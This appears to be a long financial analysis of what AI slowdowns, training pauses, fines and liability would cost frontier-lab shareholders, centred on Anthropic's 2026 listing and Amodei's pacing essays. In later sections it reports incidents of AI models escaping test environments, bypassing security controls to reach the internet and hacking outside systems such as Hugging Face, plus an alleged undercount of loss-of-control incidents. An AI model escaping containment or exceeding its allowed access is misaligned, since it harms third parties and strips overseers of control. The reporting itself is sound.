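A small fall can therefore mean that a slowdown would cost investors little, or that they think it unlikely. The table shows how large the loss from a slowdown would have to be to produce a fall of 5.3%, which is how far the chip index fell relative to the Nasdaq, or a fall of 1%, which is an illustration.

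| Rise in the probability of a slowdown | Loss implied by a 1% fall | Loss implied by a 5.3% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 50% | Impossible |
| 5 percentage points | 20% | Impossible |
| 10 percentage points | 10% | 53% |
| 25 percentage points | 4% | 21% |
| 50 percentage points | 2% | 11% |

(The table assumes that investors gave a slowdown almost no chance beforehand. If they had started at 10%, the 53% would become 50%.)

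Two cells are impossible because a share can't lose more than its whole value. So if fear of a slowdown caused the entire 5.3% fall in chip shares, investors must have raised their estimate of the probability of one by at least 5.3 percentage points.

They had several reasons not to raise it much further. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that labs weren't slowing down until they announced a moratorium on training, and that none had. The president had rejected the plan. Amodei told CBS on Sunday that China might not go along with a slowdown by US companies, and according to Scott, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed the essay as a Cold War playbook. Altman, too, said pacing did not mean stopping.

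On the other hand, the heads of several rival labs had publicly agreed on something that would limit their labs' growth, and two of them had promised to let outsiders check. I think this raised the chance of a slowdown large enough to matter to chip makers by perhaps 5 to 15 percentage points. With that rise, the table's arithmetic implies that chip makers would lose at least a third of their value if the slowdown happened.

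A single probability is also a simplification, since a slowdown could be mild or severe. For example, a mild slowdown might lower the price by 10% and a long pause might lower it by 60%. If the essay raised the probability of the mild slowdown by 20 percentage points and of the long pause by 5, the price would fall by 2% plus 3%, or 5% in total. The price alone wouldn't show how much of the fall came from each.

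The essay may also have contained good news for investors. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. Investors who believed this might have raised their estimates of what the labs would eventually earn, even while thinking a slowdown more likely. These two effects would partly cancel out, so the price change would understate the cost of a slowdown.

### Why chip makers may react more than labs

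A chip maker's sales depend on how fast its customers are expanding. Suppose the world's AI data centres have 100 units of computing capacity and are on course to have 140 in a year. Chip makers will sell 40 units for the expansion and, say, another 10 to replace old chips. If growth halves and capacity reaches only 120, they will sell 30 units instead of 50, a fall of 40%. Data centre operators will have only 14% less capacity than planned, and they can still sell all of it.

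Luria used the same logic to explain the September split, saying that if progress slows, Microsoft, Amazon and Google can stop building and collect the returns on what they already have. Luria compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged because it kept using the ones it had.

Dan Ives, another technology analyst, was optimistic about some AI companies for a different reason. If OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, Meta and other developers can use the time to catch up. Spending on chips then need not fall, because the companies catching up will keep buying. Meta's shares would rise under either account, but Nvidia's and Intel's would fall steeply only under Luria's, so his fits Monday's prices better.

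Anthropic and OpenAI don't clearly belong to either group. Like Microsoft, they could save money by training less and keep selling their existing products. But Microsoft has large businesses that don't depend on the next frontier model, whereas at least two-thirds of Anthropic's offer price depended on it. Anthropic has also made commitments to its suppliers, so it can't cut spending as freely as a company that is still deciding whether to build another data centre. The September prices suggest that chip makers are more exposed to a slowdown than the big technology companies are, but they don't show that chip makers are more exposed than the labs.

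### The following weeks

The S&P 500 ended October only about 0.5% below its close on Monday 14 September, and the Nasdaq about 3% below, based on calculations from November's index figures. The Federal Reserve also met during those weeks, so even the Nasdaq's decline isn't a measure of slowdown fears.

Anthropic's offer price in November was a quarter below the $2 trillion value that bettors thought likely in early September. That quarter is a rough upper limit on how much the calls for a slowdown reduced the company's expected value, because slower sales growth and falling technology stocks surely explain part of the gap.

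### June and July

Anthropic had raised the idea before Amodei's essay. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development if Anthropic's global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Because of those conditions, the post probably did little to change the odds of a slowdown.

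Anthropic's value still rose between May and July, so the blog post evidently didn't deter buyers, but two prices two months apart aren't enough to isolate the post's effect.

The letter that more than 1,100 AI company employees signed in late July is even harder to use as evidence. It asked the US government for support and didn't commit any company to slowing down, so investors had little reason to change their valuations that day. A lack of reaction would therefore not be evidence of how much a slowdown would cost.

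### Anthropic's listing week

The Nasdaq fell 10% in the week that Anthropic listed. The fall was not a reaction to the slowdown debate, although protesters were gathering outside Anthropic's offices at the time to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

SpaceX fell more than 6% on the Friday, about as much as Nvidia. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the falls to doubts about whether AI spending would pay off quickly enough, fears that politicians would obstruct data centres, and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership. Only the data centre fears have much to do with a slowdown, because a lab that can't get computing power has to train more slowly whatever its safety policy.

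The next few days support the Nvidia explanation. Jensen Huang's return to the company lifted its shares, and the Nasdaq regained about 6.5% (*Anthropic-Aktie trotz KI-Rally im Minus*, 2026). If fear of a slowdown had caused most of the previous week's losses, one chip maker's change of leadership should not have reversed so much of them. The 10% fall therefore doesn't belong in an estimate of what a slowdown would cost.

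Anthropic's shares fell during that rally, then dropped another 9% on the morning of 24 November. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, suggests that the drop may be due to a new rival backed by Nvidia and a warning from a prominent analyst. If so, competition cost Anthropic's staff more in one morning than any news of a slowdown has visibly cost them. But CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, fell 8% the same morning, so much of the drop may have been unrelated to Anthropic's position in the race.

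### The November delay

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was putting back the training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). No lab had announced an actual delay in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would limit how fast labs use AI to improve AI, including a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next.

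Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq rose 1.45%. Even if the stock usually moves twice as much as the index, the market accounts for only 2.9 percentage points of the gain, leaving about 13 for other causes. The employees' awards gained about $41 billion that day.

Taken at face value, this would mean that delaying a model makes employees richer, and some investors may have believed it. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports the view that stronger safety measures had increased trust in the company, and also mentions investors buying because the shares had recently been cheap.

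But the rise had started before the essay, with Anthropic's stock gaining 11% on the previous trading day. Over the weekend, rumours spread that the company had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and Reuters reported that it had discovered a weakness in a method designed to withstand quantum computers. Investors were paying attention to that news, as shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose 11.9% and 10.1% on Monday. Such a discovery could raise Anthropic's price by suggesting that its models were further ahead than people had thought.

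The timing also counts against the essay as the main cause. It was public before the market opened, so most of its effect should have appeared in the opening price. Yet the shares gained another 8% during the day.

Alphabet rose 7.4%. Google's stake in Anthropic gained about $26 billion, which explains less than a quarter of Alphabet's rise, so something else also lifted AI companies. Chip makers rose 2.74%, the opposite of their reaction in September.

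The difference may be partly because investors had already heard the argument. By late November they knew that Amodei wanted to slow down, but not by how much. Six weeks at one company is a small delay, and the essay called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". Investors who had feared something stricter could reasonably have decided after reading it that a long pause was less likely, and paid more for the stock.

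The delay may still have lowered Anthropic's share price. In its first ten days of trading, the stock closed up or down 7% or more on at least four days. Nobody could detect a 3% loss among swings that large, though it would cost someone with $10 million of stock $300,000. When the shares hit a record on 3 December, the news was again about cryptography. EconoTimes reports that US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat to the encryption in use.

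## What would a delay or pause cost, if one company waits and if all wait?

If every frontier lab stopped developing new models for a year and then carried on as before, Anthropic's share price should fall by 8% or 9%, about as much as it fell on its second day of trading. A single 90-day wait would cost about 2%. If Anthropic waited alone, it would also risk losing its lead, and a year's wait could then cost it half its value or more. These estimates assume investors know when the pause will end, and the losses could be much larger if they don't.

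### If every company waits

In the simplest case, a joint pause postpones future profits without shrinking them. An investor who wants a return of 12% a year will pay about 89 cents today for a dollar due in a year. If all of a lab's future profits arrive a year late, each of those dollars is worth 11% less today, and so is the whole stream. For a pause of T years and a required return of r, the value falls by

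1 − e^(−r × T)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The formula applies only to the frontier-dependent part of the price, since a pause doesn't postpone cash or sales of existing models. That part is at least two-thirds of Anthropic's offer price, and the table uses 67%.

| Length of pause | Fall in frontier-dependent value | Fall in share price | Loss on a $10 million holding |
|---|---|---|---|
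| Six weeks | 1.4% | 0.9% | $90,000 |
| 60 days | 2.0% | 1.3% | $130,000 |
| 90 days | 2.9% | 2.0% | $200,000 |
| One year | 11% | 7.6% | $760,000 |
| Three years | 30% | 20% | $2.0 million |

At the higher estimate of the frontier-dependent share, 78%, a one-year pause would reduce the value of the stock by 8.8% and a three-year pause would reduce it by 24%. The return investors require matters more. A one-year pause would reduce the value by 12% if they require 20% a year, and by 5% if they require 8%.

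The formula doesn't include the lab's growth rate because a pause would only postpone the growth. Anthropic's revenue needs to grow by 44% a year. With a one-year pause, it would be $294 billion in 2031 instead of $424 billion, or 31% lower, but it would reach $424 billion in 2032. Shareholders would therefore lose one year's return.

This generously assumes that profits will be as large after the pause as they would have been without it, that the labs can postpone their costs too, and that no imitator can use the time to catch up.

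### Amodei's proposed waiting period

Amodei's November essay proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier AI development more generally. Under the speed limit, a lab that trained a much stronger model would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

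A single wait of that length would cost shareholders 1% to 2%. But the rule would apply to each new generation, so the delays would add up. Suppose a lab trains a much stronger model every six months, or about 182 days, and makes no progress while it waits. A 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to 242 days and slow progress by a quarter, while a 90-day wait would stretch it to 272 days and slow progress by a third.

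| | Single 60-day wait | 60 days every generation | Single 90-day wait | 90 days every generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the tenth generation | 60 days | 600 days | 90 days | 900 days |
| Fall in frontier-dependent value | 2.0% | 18% | 2.9% | 26% |
| Fall in share price | 1.3% | 12% | 2.0% | 17% |

The table treats all the frontier-dependent value as coming from models about ten generations ahead, which a lab on this cycle would reach in five years without the wait. The delay would be shorter for nearer models and longer for more distant ones. If the agency lengthened the wait to 180 days, progress would slow by roughly half, and the share price would fall by about 30%.

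In practice the labs would make some progress during each wait, because their researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei describes the rule as restricting research, so the labs could presumably sell the new model to customers straight away.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027. The median estimates were that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though the ranges were very wide. A five-month delay would lower Anthropic's share price by about 3%, far less than the 12% to 17% in the table.

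The cost also depends on how fast investors expected progress to be. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signatory of the July employees' letter who had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. If investors had priced the shares for today's rate, the price might not fall at all, because it never included the faster progress that the slowdown would prevent.

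### What the formula leaves out

#### Computing contracts

Labs can't postpone all their costs. Anthropic has promised to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and some of the contracts may require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's current annual revenue. Another $381 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year.

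Not all of Anthropic's commitments are fixed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), written before the total rose slightly, reports that $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights. Some suppliers, including Google, are also large shareholders. Google would lose more if Anthropic's share price collapsed than if it gave Anthropic another year to pay some of its bills, so Google might agree to new terms.

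If half the computing is for training and research, as assumed earlier, a one-year pause would leave about $35 billion of it idle, and Anthropic would have to buy that computing again later. That is a little over 2% of Anthropic's value. The loss in the first year may be smaller, because Anthropic could use the idle machines to serve customers instead of renting extra ones at short notice. It probably couldn't resell much of the spare capacity during a joint pause, because other labs would have some too.

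#### Cash

Anthropic's $249 billion of cash would last into the fifth year of a pause if its revenue stopped growing and its costs other than computing stayed at roughly $20 billion a year. Its spending would exceed its revenue by about $23 billion in the first year and $69 billion in each following year. If revenue instead fell by a quarter each year, the cash would run out in the fourth year.

According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing around a low-growth forecast, near the tenth percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. A pause that stopped revenue growth for several years would presumably be worse than that forecast. A lab with less cash would have to sell new shares during the pause, probably at a low price, which would shrink its employees' share of the company.

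#### Existing models

A joint pause also helps the labs keep customers on their existing models, because no better ones come out during it. If Anthropic's profits from existing models would otherwise fall by 25% a year, holding them steady for one year would add about $19 billion to its value, and holding them steady for three years would add about $52 billion.

Savings on training don't count as a further gain. The formula already moves the cost of training along with the profits, so adding the savings would count them twice.

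| Effect on Anthropic's share price | One-year pause | Three-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed profits | −7.6% | −20% |
| Idle computing | −2.2% | −8% |
| Existing models keep customers for longer | +1.3% | +3.5% |
| Total | −8.5% | −25% |

#### Imitators

A pause that stops labs from going beyond today's best models would still let weaker labs catch up. Rolfes writes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are already narrowing the gap on performance tests. Their suppliers don't yet offer the support and software integrations that keep large customers with Anthropic, but a long pause would give them time to build both.

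Competition from cheap rivals could easily matter more than the computing contracts. If it permanently cut Anthropic's profit margins, the company's value could fall to Rolfes's bear case, about 84% below the offer price. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the probability of that outcome would lower the share price by another 8%.

#### A pause with no end date

Governments might not say how long a pause would last, but that uncertainty alone wouldn't increase the loss. If a pause has the same chance of ending each month and lasts three years on average, frontier-dependent value falls by 26%, compared with 30% for a pause of exactly three years. The loss is smaller because the profits gained if the pause ends a year early, for example, are worth more today than the profits lost if it ends a year late.

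The main risk to shareholders is that a pause becomes permanent. Suppose investors think there is an 80% chance that a pause will last one year and a 20% chance that it will be permanent. Frontier-dependent value then falls by 29%, instead of the 11% it would lose if the pause were certain to last one year, and the share price falls by about 19%. The price might keep falling during the pause, as each extension made a permanent one seem more likely.

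Some advocates of a pause want it to last much longer than a year. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risks very small, and that this probably requires a deal with China because the US lead is far shorter than the slowdown needed. A ten-year delay would remove 70% of frontier-dependent value, or 47% of Anthropic's share price, even if everyone knew the end date.

### If one company waits

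A company that waits alone bears the cost of the delay and may also lose its position. The expected loss is roughly

D + p × V

where D is the cost of the delay itself, p is the chance that waiting costs the company its lead, and V is the part of the share price that goes with the lead.

The chance that a company loses its lead while it waits depends on how long leads last. If Rolfes's half-life of six to twelve months means that a lead has a 50% chance of surviving that long without a new model, the chance of losing it is 8% to 15% in six weeks, 16% to 29% in 90 days and 50% to 75% in a year. Consistent with this, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

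The lead is harder to value. A few weak months cost Anthropic somewhere between 4% and 25% of its value earlier this year, while losing the lead for good might cost about 84%. The table uses a 10% loss for a company that loses the lead and later regains it.

| Wait | All labs wait | One lab waits, and would regain a lost lead | One lab waits, and would never regain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.9% | 1.7% to 2.4% | 7% to 13% |
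| 90 days | 2.0% | 3.5% to 4.8% | 15% to 26% |
| One year | 7.6% | 13% to 15% | 50% to 71% |

(Adding the two parts slightly overstates the largest losses, because a lab that has lost its lead has less future profit to postpone.)

The middle column is probably closer to the truth for a wait of a few weeks. Rolfes estimates that Claude Code has 54% of the market for AI coding tools in large companies, and few of those customers would switch over a six-week gap. Many would switch after a year of better models from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic would also have fallen behind in using AI for its own research. The last column is therefore more realistic for a one-year wait, though a permanent loss still isn't certain.

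Waiting alone might bring some benefits. Amodei argues that rivals often copy a safety practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. If rivals copied a delay, the company would no longer be waiting alone. Customers might also pay more for a supplier they trusted.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay on Anthropic's plans to go public, expresses doubt that customers would reward restraint in training. When Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude, it lost a $200 million contract but gained a public reputation for standing firm. But customers rarely see a decision not to train a model, although Amodei did announce the November delay.

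### What have actual delays cost?

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by more than a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company used the time to make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with its competitors and affect its revenue growth.

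This may be the delay Amodei announced eleven days after the listing, since he gave the security of model weights as one of the main reasons for it. If so, people who bought shares at $83 could already have read about most of it. That is another reason not to treat the share price's jump on 30 November as a measure of what the delay was worth.

Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the revenue it will lose, and the effect can't appear in its results until the delayed model would have been on sale. Its quarterly revenue grew by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If new models accounted for half of that growth, a similar model arriving six weeks late would cost the company about $1.2 billion, or 7% of a quarter's revenue. Investors might not notice, since growth varies by much more than that from quarter to quarter.

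The delay may also have barely slowed the research. In Lifland's model, postponing one pre-training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. So a lab that delays can lose part of its commercial lead without slowing AI progress much.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September because an internal model had bypassed security controls to reach the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Days later, it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing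 tasks but did not meet the company's safety standard (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

These delays don't seem to have done lasting damage to OpenAI's value, since its latest fundraising target is well above its March valuation. But OpenAI had lowered that target, possibly in part because of the delays. The two labs also waited within a few months of each other. If each loses about six weeks, their relative positions change little, and the cost to each is closer to that of a joint pause than to that of pausing alone.

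### Why a lab might support a joint pause and refuse to pause alone

On the figures so far, any pause makes shareholders poorer. They have a purely financial reason to support one only if it prevents other losses, such as those from an accident that destroys the company or frightens governments into imposing much harsher rules.

Suppose two labs are each considering a 90-day wait. Waiting costs a lab 2%. If only one lab waits, it loses another 3% to its rival. Each lab that waits also makes an accident less likely, which is worth 2% to both labs.

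| | Lab B continues | Lab B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A continues | No change for either | A gains 5%, B loses 3% |
| Lab A waits | A loses 3%, B gains 5% | Both gain 2% |

Each lab makes 3% more by continuing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both waited than if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a law or an enforceable agreement solves it by removing the option to continue while the other waits. A lab's managers can therefore sincerely ask for a law that makes both labs wait, even if they wouldn't have their own lab wait alone.

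The numbers are invented, and different ones could change the result. If waiting made accidents much less likely, a lab would gain by waiting even if it waited alone. If waiting had no effect on accidents, both labs would prefer to continue.

The writer Scott Alexander started a debate in November by arguing against campaigns for labs to stop unilaterally. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander prefers a pause that includes every company and government or, failing that, one among the companies that care most about safety. Decker (2026) makes an economic case against stopping alone in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. Decker argues that labs need a lead and some power over prices to afford costly precautions, so if the leaders stopped, others would catch up and companies would take more risks.

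Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause alone and resume if nobody follows. During the pause, its researchers would work on safety and on improving its products. This would cost shareholders much less than an indefinite pause, because the company would risk a few months of its lead and the product work would help it keep customers.

Irving points out that if companies agreed to pause only if their rivals did, each would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others were really pausing, and companies rarely act on evidence like that.

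Other critics reject the financial comparison altogether. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Someone who holds that view wouldn't change their mind if a pause lowered the share price by 5% instead of 2%.

### Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause

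Anthropic once had a policy that implied it would pause alone. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became more powerful faster than the company could develop safeguards. The policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them.

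Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The company replaced it with nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. Some safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argued that a lab that pauses alone lets the developers with the weakest protections take the lead.

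GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, largely accepted this reasoning. It noted that Anthropic hadn't weakened its existing safeguards, and thought a promise the company wouldn't keep was worse than an honest statement of its limits. But it warned that companies that had modelled their own policies on Anthropic's might now weaken them.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic's defence may be entirely true but still shows how little freedom the company has. In the same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors who expected very fast growth. The essay also notes that the company loosened its policy in steps as its valuation rose. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, had already lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after an earlier revision in October 2024, and then to 1.7 a year later.

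The rising valuation made the promise more expensive in dollars. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published the policy, so a 7.6% loss from a one-year joint pause would have been about $300 million. At the offer price, it would be $114 billion. But the percentage loss is the same, and competition also grew over those years, so the timing alone doesn't show that money was the reason for the change.

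Anthropic also has some legal room to put safety ahead of its share price, because it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that these duties may reduce the value of their shares. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, or has no real choice.

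In October, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators even if no other company did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later the company went a little further by delaying its next model and promising, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that even over six generations these waits would add up to less than three months, and criticises Amodei for making the longer wait depend on rivals.

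By the formula above, a single 14-day wait would cost Anthropic less than 1% of its share price if it waited alone. A 90-day wait alone would cost about 4%, or far more if Anthropic lost its lead and never regained it. The company has adopted the 14-day wait and asked for a law that would impose the 90-day wait on everyone. A company protecting its share price would do that, but so would one that believed, as Amodei says he does, that being ahead gives it more influence over its rivals' safety practices.

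## Would strict rules lower the value of employees' stock, or raise it?

Laws that make labs publish safety plans, report incidents and pay fines would cost Anthropic's shareholders well under 1% of their stock's value. They could raise it if they brought the company customers or prevented an accident that would have led to harsher laws. Laws that stop a lab from selling or training its best models could easily cost shareholders 10% or more. Someone with $10 million of Anthropic stock therefore stands to lose well under $100,000 from most of the AI laws passed so far, but could easily lose $1 million or more if a government used some of the powers it already has.

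### Compliance costs

Two US states have passed laws aimed at frontier labs. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

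Estimates of what either law costs a frontier lab are hard to find. The closest comparison is California's consumer privacy law. In a 2019 assessment for the state's attorney general, the consultancy Berkeley Economic Advising and Research estimated that a company with more than 500 employees would initially spend about $2 million to comply.

A frontier lab has to do more than that, because it must test its models as well as write about them. Suppose that complying with all AI laws takes 200 people who each cost $1 million a year. At a required return of 12%, a permanent cost of $200 million a year lowers the company's value by $1.7 billion, which is 0.11% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value at the offer price. Even if a fifth of Anthropic's 5,300 employees worked only on compliance, its value would fall by only about 0.6%.

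Amodei has asked for more supervision than these laws provide. In August he endorsed a central regulator like FINRA, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). FINRA, the body that US stockbrokers pay to police their own industry, spends well over $1 billion a year. If an AI version cost $1.5 billion a year and Anthropic paid a third of it, the company's value would fall by $4.2 billion, or 0.3%.

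### Fines

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, according to a CNBC article quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). A fine of 3% of that would be $1.0 billion, or 0.07% of the company's value. Someone with $10 million of stock would lose about $6,600.

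The Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year, so the limit lags behind Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), so the largest fine it could have received in 2026 was about $138 million. In 2027 the limit will be at least $1.5 billion if fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's. That would still be only 0.1% of the company's value.

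The Commission may also fine a company much less than the maximum. The largest fine so far under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023. That was about 1% of Meta's annual revenue, and the law allowed up to 4%.

### Losing a market

The Commission can also restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The EU's share of total revenue is unknown, but 10% to 20% seems a reasonable guess.

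Anthropic's business, excluding cash, was worth about $1.26 trillion at the offer price. If the EU accounts for 10% to 20% of that, losing the EU market for good would cost $126 billion to $251 billion, or 8% to 17% of the share price. Even the low figure is more than a hundred times the fine.

In the short run, profits could fall by a much larger percentage than sales. If the EU accounts for 15% of Anthropic's revenue, its share is $10.2 billion a year, which is at least as much as the company's entire adjusted profit. That profit is $7.4 billion a year if the third-quarter margin was 11%, and $10.2 billion if it was 15%. Anthropic couldn't easily cut its costs to match, because The Next Web reports that most of its largest computing contracts either can't be cancelled or require payment regardless of usage. But with fewer customers to serve, it could rent less computing power at short notice.

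A permanent ban is also unlikely. The Commission would more likely hold back one model until the company fixed a problem with it. If Anthropic lost all its EU sales for six months and then got them back, it would lose about $5 billion of revenue, or 0.3% of its value. The loss would be larger if customers switched to OpenAI in the meantime and stayed there.

Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The AI Act exempts research done before a model goes on the market, so it isn't clear that it covers these tests. If it does, the two companies would face the same penalties at about the same time, and neither would gain much advantage over the other.

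### Liability for harm

A liability law makes a company pay for the damage its product causes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that its maker was careless.

Ordinary legal claims would have to be very large to affect the value of employees' stock much. Caproasia reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had used in training. That was 0.8% of the company's value at the time, and the same payment would be 0.1% of its value today.

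A disaster is harder to price. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares, so the worst case for them is bankruptcy. If q is the yearly chance of a claim that bankrupts the company and r is the return investors require, a business with steady profits loses this fraction of its value:

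q / (r + q)

With q at 1% and r at 12%, that is 7.7%, or $770,000 on a $10 million holding. Part of this risk exists regardless of the law, because a lab whose model caused a catastrophe would lose its customers. A liability law adds only the risk from catastrophes the company would otherwise have survived.

The warnings in the prospectus may also affect such claims. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already circumvented them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). This warning protects the company against shareholder lawsuits, but it could help an injured person's lawyer argue that Anthropic knew its safeguards were inadequate.

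### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July cyberattack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

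The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count many more violations. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, the courts counted each misleading communication, and the company ended up owing $302 million. A penalty of that size would be about 0.04% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

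California is also asking for restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, but its public nuisance claim could cost OpenAI the most. On that claim, Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the order made OpenAI stop training for 90 days while it rebuilt its safeguards, it would cost the company 3.5% to 4.8% of its value, or $30 billion to $41 billion, based on the estimates for a lab that waits alone and later regains any lost lead. That is about a hundred times the Johnson & Johnson penalty.

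Public nuisance claims can also lead to very large payments when the harm is widespread. Drug makers, distributors and pharmacies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion over opioids. The Hugging Face attack caused no comparable harm. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets.

According to Boone's article, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. If so, the remedy may eventually apply to every lab, and OpenAI's staff would lose less than if the court restricted only OpenAI.

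### Limits on training

No major law yet restricts how fast a lab may train models. Amodei has made the most detailed proposal for such a restriction. A mandatory 60- to 90-day wait after every model generation would lower Anthropic's share price by 12% to 17% if the labs made no progress during the wait.

The table lists these estimates. All are for Anthropic at the offer price, and they include only costs, not the company's possible gains.

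| Rule | Example | Cost | Share of value | Loss on $10 million of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 200 staff working on it permanently | $1.7 billion | 0.1% | $11,000 |
| Fine | 3% of nine months' revenue | $1.0 billion | 0.07% | $6,600 |
| Liability, ordinary | A payment as large as the authors' settlement | $1.5 billion | 0.1% | $10,000 |
| Liability, extreme | A 1% yearly chance of bankruptcy | $116 billion | 7.7% | $770,000 |
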